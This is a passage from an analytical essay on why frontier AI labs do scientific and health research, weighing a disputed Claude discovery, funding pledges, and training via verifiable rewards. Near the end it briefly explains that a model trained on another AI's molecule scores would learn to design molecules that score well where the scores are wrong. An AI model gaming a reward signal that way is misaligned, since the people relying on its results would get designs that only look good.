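A research group in Copenhagen gave a different account. It had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since Claude could have read the findings and still contributed something new. But if Claude started from the group's work, the episode is much weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries by itself.

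The group's exchanges with Claude and dated laboratory records from both sides would help settle the dispute. Anthropic and Amodei had reason to emphasise Claude's role, since Anthropic filed to sell shares a month later, and the Copenhagen scientists had reason to emphasise their own, since being first helps researchers' careers.

Even an undisputed discovery would be a long way from a treatment. Jennifer Doudna, who pioneered CRISPR, noted in a question to Hassabis that the tool can already target nearly any DNA sequence. For most genetic diseases, she said, scientists still do not fully understand which DNA changes cause the disease, especially in the 98 percent of the genome that doesn't code for proteins. A new editing enzyme might be safer or easier to deliver into cells, but it would not help doctors identify which DNA to edit.

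### Meta and xAI

Meta's researchers built ESMFold, a rival to AlphaFold based on a language model trained on protein sequences, and used it to predict the shapes of hundreds of millions of proteins. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Meta had disbanded the team that spring as it moved towards commercial AI. Some of the researchers founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, which in 2025 became part of Biohub, the research organisation that Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, fund as philanthropists. Zuckerberg therefore still pays for research on disease, but separately from Meta's efforts to compete in AI. xAI has no known programme to develop medicines.

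### How the mission and the money are related

Lab leaders usually say commercial success and public benefit support each other, while their critics say one crowds out the other. There are at least four accounts of how the two are related, and more than one can be true of the same lab.

#### Product revenue pays for the mission

Google's profits funded DeepMind for years before AlphaFold existed, and DeepMind then released AlphaFold's predicted protein structures for free. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI, so it grows when the company succeeds against Google or Anthropic. The foundation's grants rose from $7.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025, and it promised at least $1 billion over the following year.

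But the $1 billion is less than 1 percent of the value of the foundation's stake, although shares in a private company are hard to sell. At $1 billion a year, fulfilling the $25 billion pledge would take 25 years.

OpenAI's earlier history is also evidence against the account. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its commercial subsidiary. Much of the drop came from research moving to the new company. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told WTOP News that tax forms capture such activity poorly, and that whether the company's products serve humanity matters just as much.

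#### The mission attracts staff, investors and goodwill

OpenAI made its $25 billion pledge in October 2025, the month it finalised an agreement with regulators that made it easier for investors to profit from the company. OpenAI wanted permission to become more commercial, so it had an obvious reason to show that the public would benefit. Hassabis's wish for AI to prove its value to the world also concerns public opinion as well as medicine.

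Mark Chen rejects this reading of OpenAI's scientific work. He told The Economist that "we just genuinely care about this endeavour" and that many of the company's researchers were scientists or mathematicians first. If so, interesting science would help OpenAI keep them, which supports the reading he rejects even if he is sincere.

The evidence that investors care about the mission is weaker. In Isomorphic Labs' funding announcement (2026), the Sequoia partner Konstantine Buhler called using AI to improve health one of the most important challenges of our generation. But he told reporters he was confident in the company because it had found scaling laws, meaning that its models improve predictably with more compute and data. That reason would also be enough for an investor with no interest in curing disease.

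#### Rivalry displaces the mission

Hassabis's testimony and Meta's decision to disband its protein team are the best evidence for this account. Meta disbanded the team within months of ChatGPT's release, but it also cut thousands of other jobs that year, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to rivalry and how much to cost. The health agents that OpenAI postponed were products, and no one has shown that postponing them delayed a treatment.

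Isomorphic is the strongest evidence that work on curing disease can grow despite the AI race. It raised more money as the race between the labs intensified, and outside investors made it less dependent on Alphabet's budget. It competes mainly with drug developers, such as Chai Discovery and Insilico Medicine, which have different customers and deadlines from chatbot makers. A lab may find it easier to protect a slow project from the AI race by moving it into a separate company.

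#### Science is the next training ground

The fourth account, suggested by The Economist, is that labs do science to improve their models. The magazine notes that AI companies sell their services to accountancies and media outlets without entering those industries, but do scientific research themselves. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind told the magazine that science and mathematics are a "playground" of grand challenges that drive innovation in AI.

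The method behind this account is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks each of a model's attempts right or wrong. Nobody has to read the answers, so a lab can use the method on a very large number of problems.

The problems can't be too easy or too hard. Suppose the model attempts each problem eight times and training rewards the attempts that beat the group's average, as in the method DeepSeek published. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

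| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that eight attempts give the model something to learn from |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

A model that solves 99 percent of a benchmark learns from only about one problem in thirteen. Someone has to solve an exam question before writing its answer key, but a proof checker needs no answer in advance, so unsolved mathematics can replace the problems the model already solves. Someone writes the claim in a formal language, and the checker tests whether each step of a proposed proof follows from the last.

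Famous open problems aren't enough because a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing, as the bottom row of the table shows. A lab needs many problems just within the model's reach, such as the intermediate steps of a long proof. OpenAI's hundreds of smaller results this autumn fit that need better than a single famous solution does.

Biology supplies hard problems too, but checking the answers takes longer. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains the foundation's data grants by this difference. People can verify a breakthrough in parts of mathematics without collecting new data, whereas many remaining advances against disease will need new observations. One project the grants support, OpenADMET, will test AI models in blinded competitions on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules. The organisers have the measured answers but withhold them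 from the models, so a computer can mark the predictions.

An AI lab could avoid waiting for laboratory tests by having one AI system score the molecules another designs. But Isomorphic's system correctly predicts where unfamiliar molecules bind only about half the time, and a model trained on such scores would learn to design molecules that score well even where the scores are wrong. Drug design will therefore continue to depend on laboratory tests.

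Labs that do science mainly to train models would probably favour mathematics and computing over disease research, where results take years. OpenAI's record in 2026 and its goal of an automated AI researcher both fit this. The Economist points out that a good AI scientist might also be good at building better AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI systems to be fully capable of that by 2028. Isomorphic doesn't fit, because it is spending billions of dollars on work that is slow and expensive to check. It builds specialised models, so its results may do little to improve Gemini.

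### What would separate the accounts

| Account | Share of compute and staff | Work that has no product | Results in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue pays for the mission | Health spending grows with revenue | Continues, and grows in good years | Arrive slowly but steadily |
| The mission attracts support | Stays small compared with the publicity | Continues while it brings in staff or praise | Matter less than announcements |
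| Rivalry displaces the mission | Falls after a competitor pulls ahead | Stops, or turns into a product | Arrive late because people or chips moved |
| Science trains models | Grows fastest where computers can check answers | Continues while it improves models | Are a by-product |

No frontier lab publishes the share of its compute or staff devoted to health, so there are no real figures for the first column. Testing the third account would require figures over time, to see whether the share fell after events such as the release of Gemini 3 or Claude Code and whether it recovered when the lab regained its lead.

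Work without a product is easier to see. Hassabis says a small team at the European Bioinformatics Institute still updates the AlphaFold database every year, and the structures remain free. This fits the first two accounts better than the fourth, since updating a database does little to improve Gemini. The updates are also cheap, so they are a weak test of what Alphabet would give up for science. A harder test would be a medical project that needs as many chips as a major Gemini training run and has no prospect of producing revenue or better models. No lab is known to be running one.

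Results in patients would be the most persuasive evidence, but the frontier labs have none. No regulator has approved an AI-designed drug, and the one NDTV describes as in a late-stage trial, in China, comes from Insilico Medicine, which is not a frontier lab. Hassabis says about 10 percent of drugs get through all the clinical stages. If 20 of Isomorphic's programmes reached trials and succeeded at that rate, two would be approved on average, with a 12 percent chance that none would be. Most trials take years, so those results would probably arrive in the 2030s.
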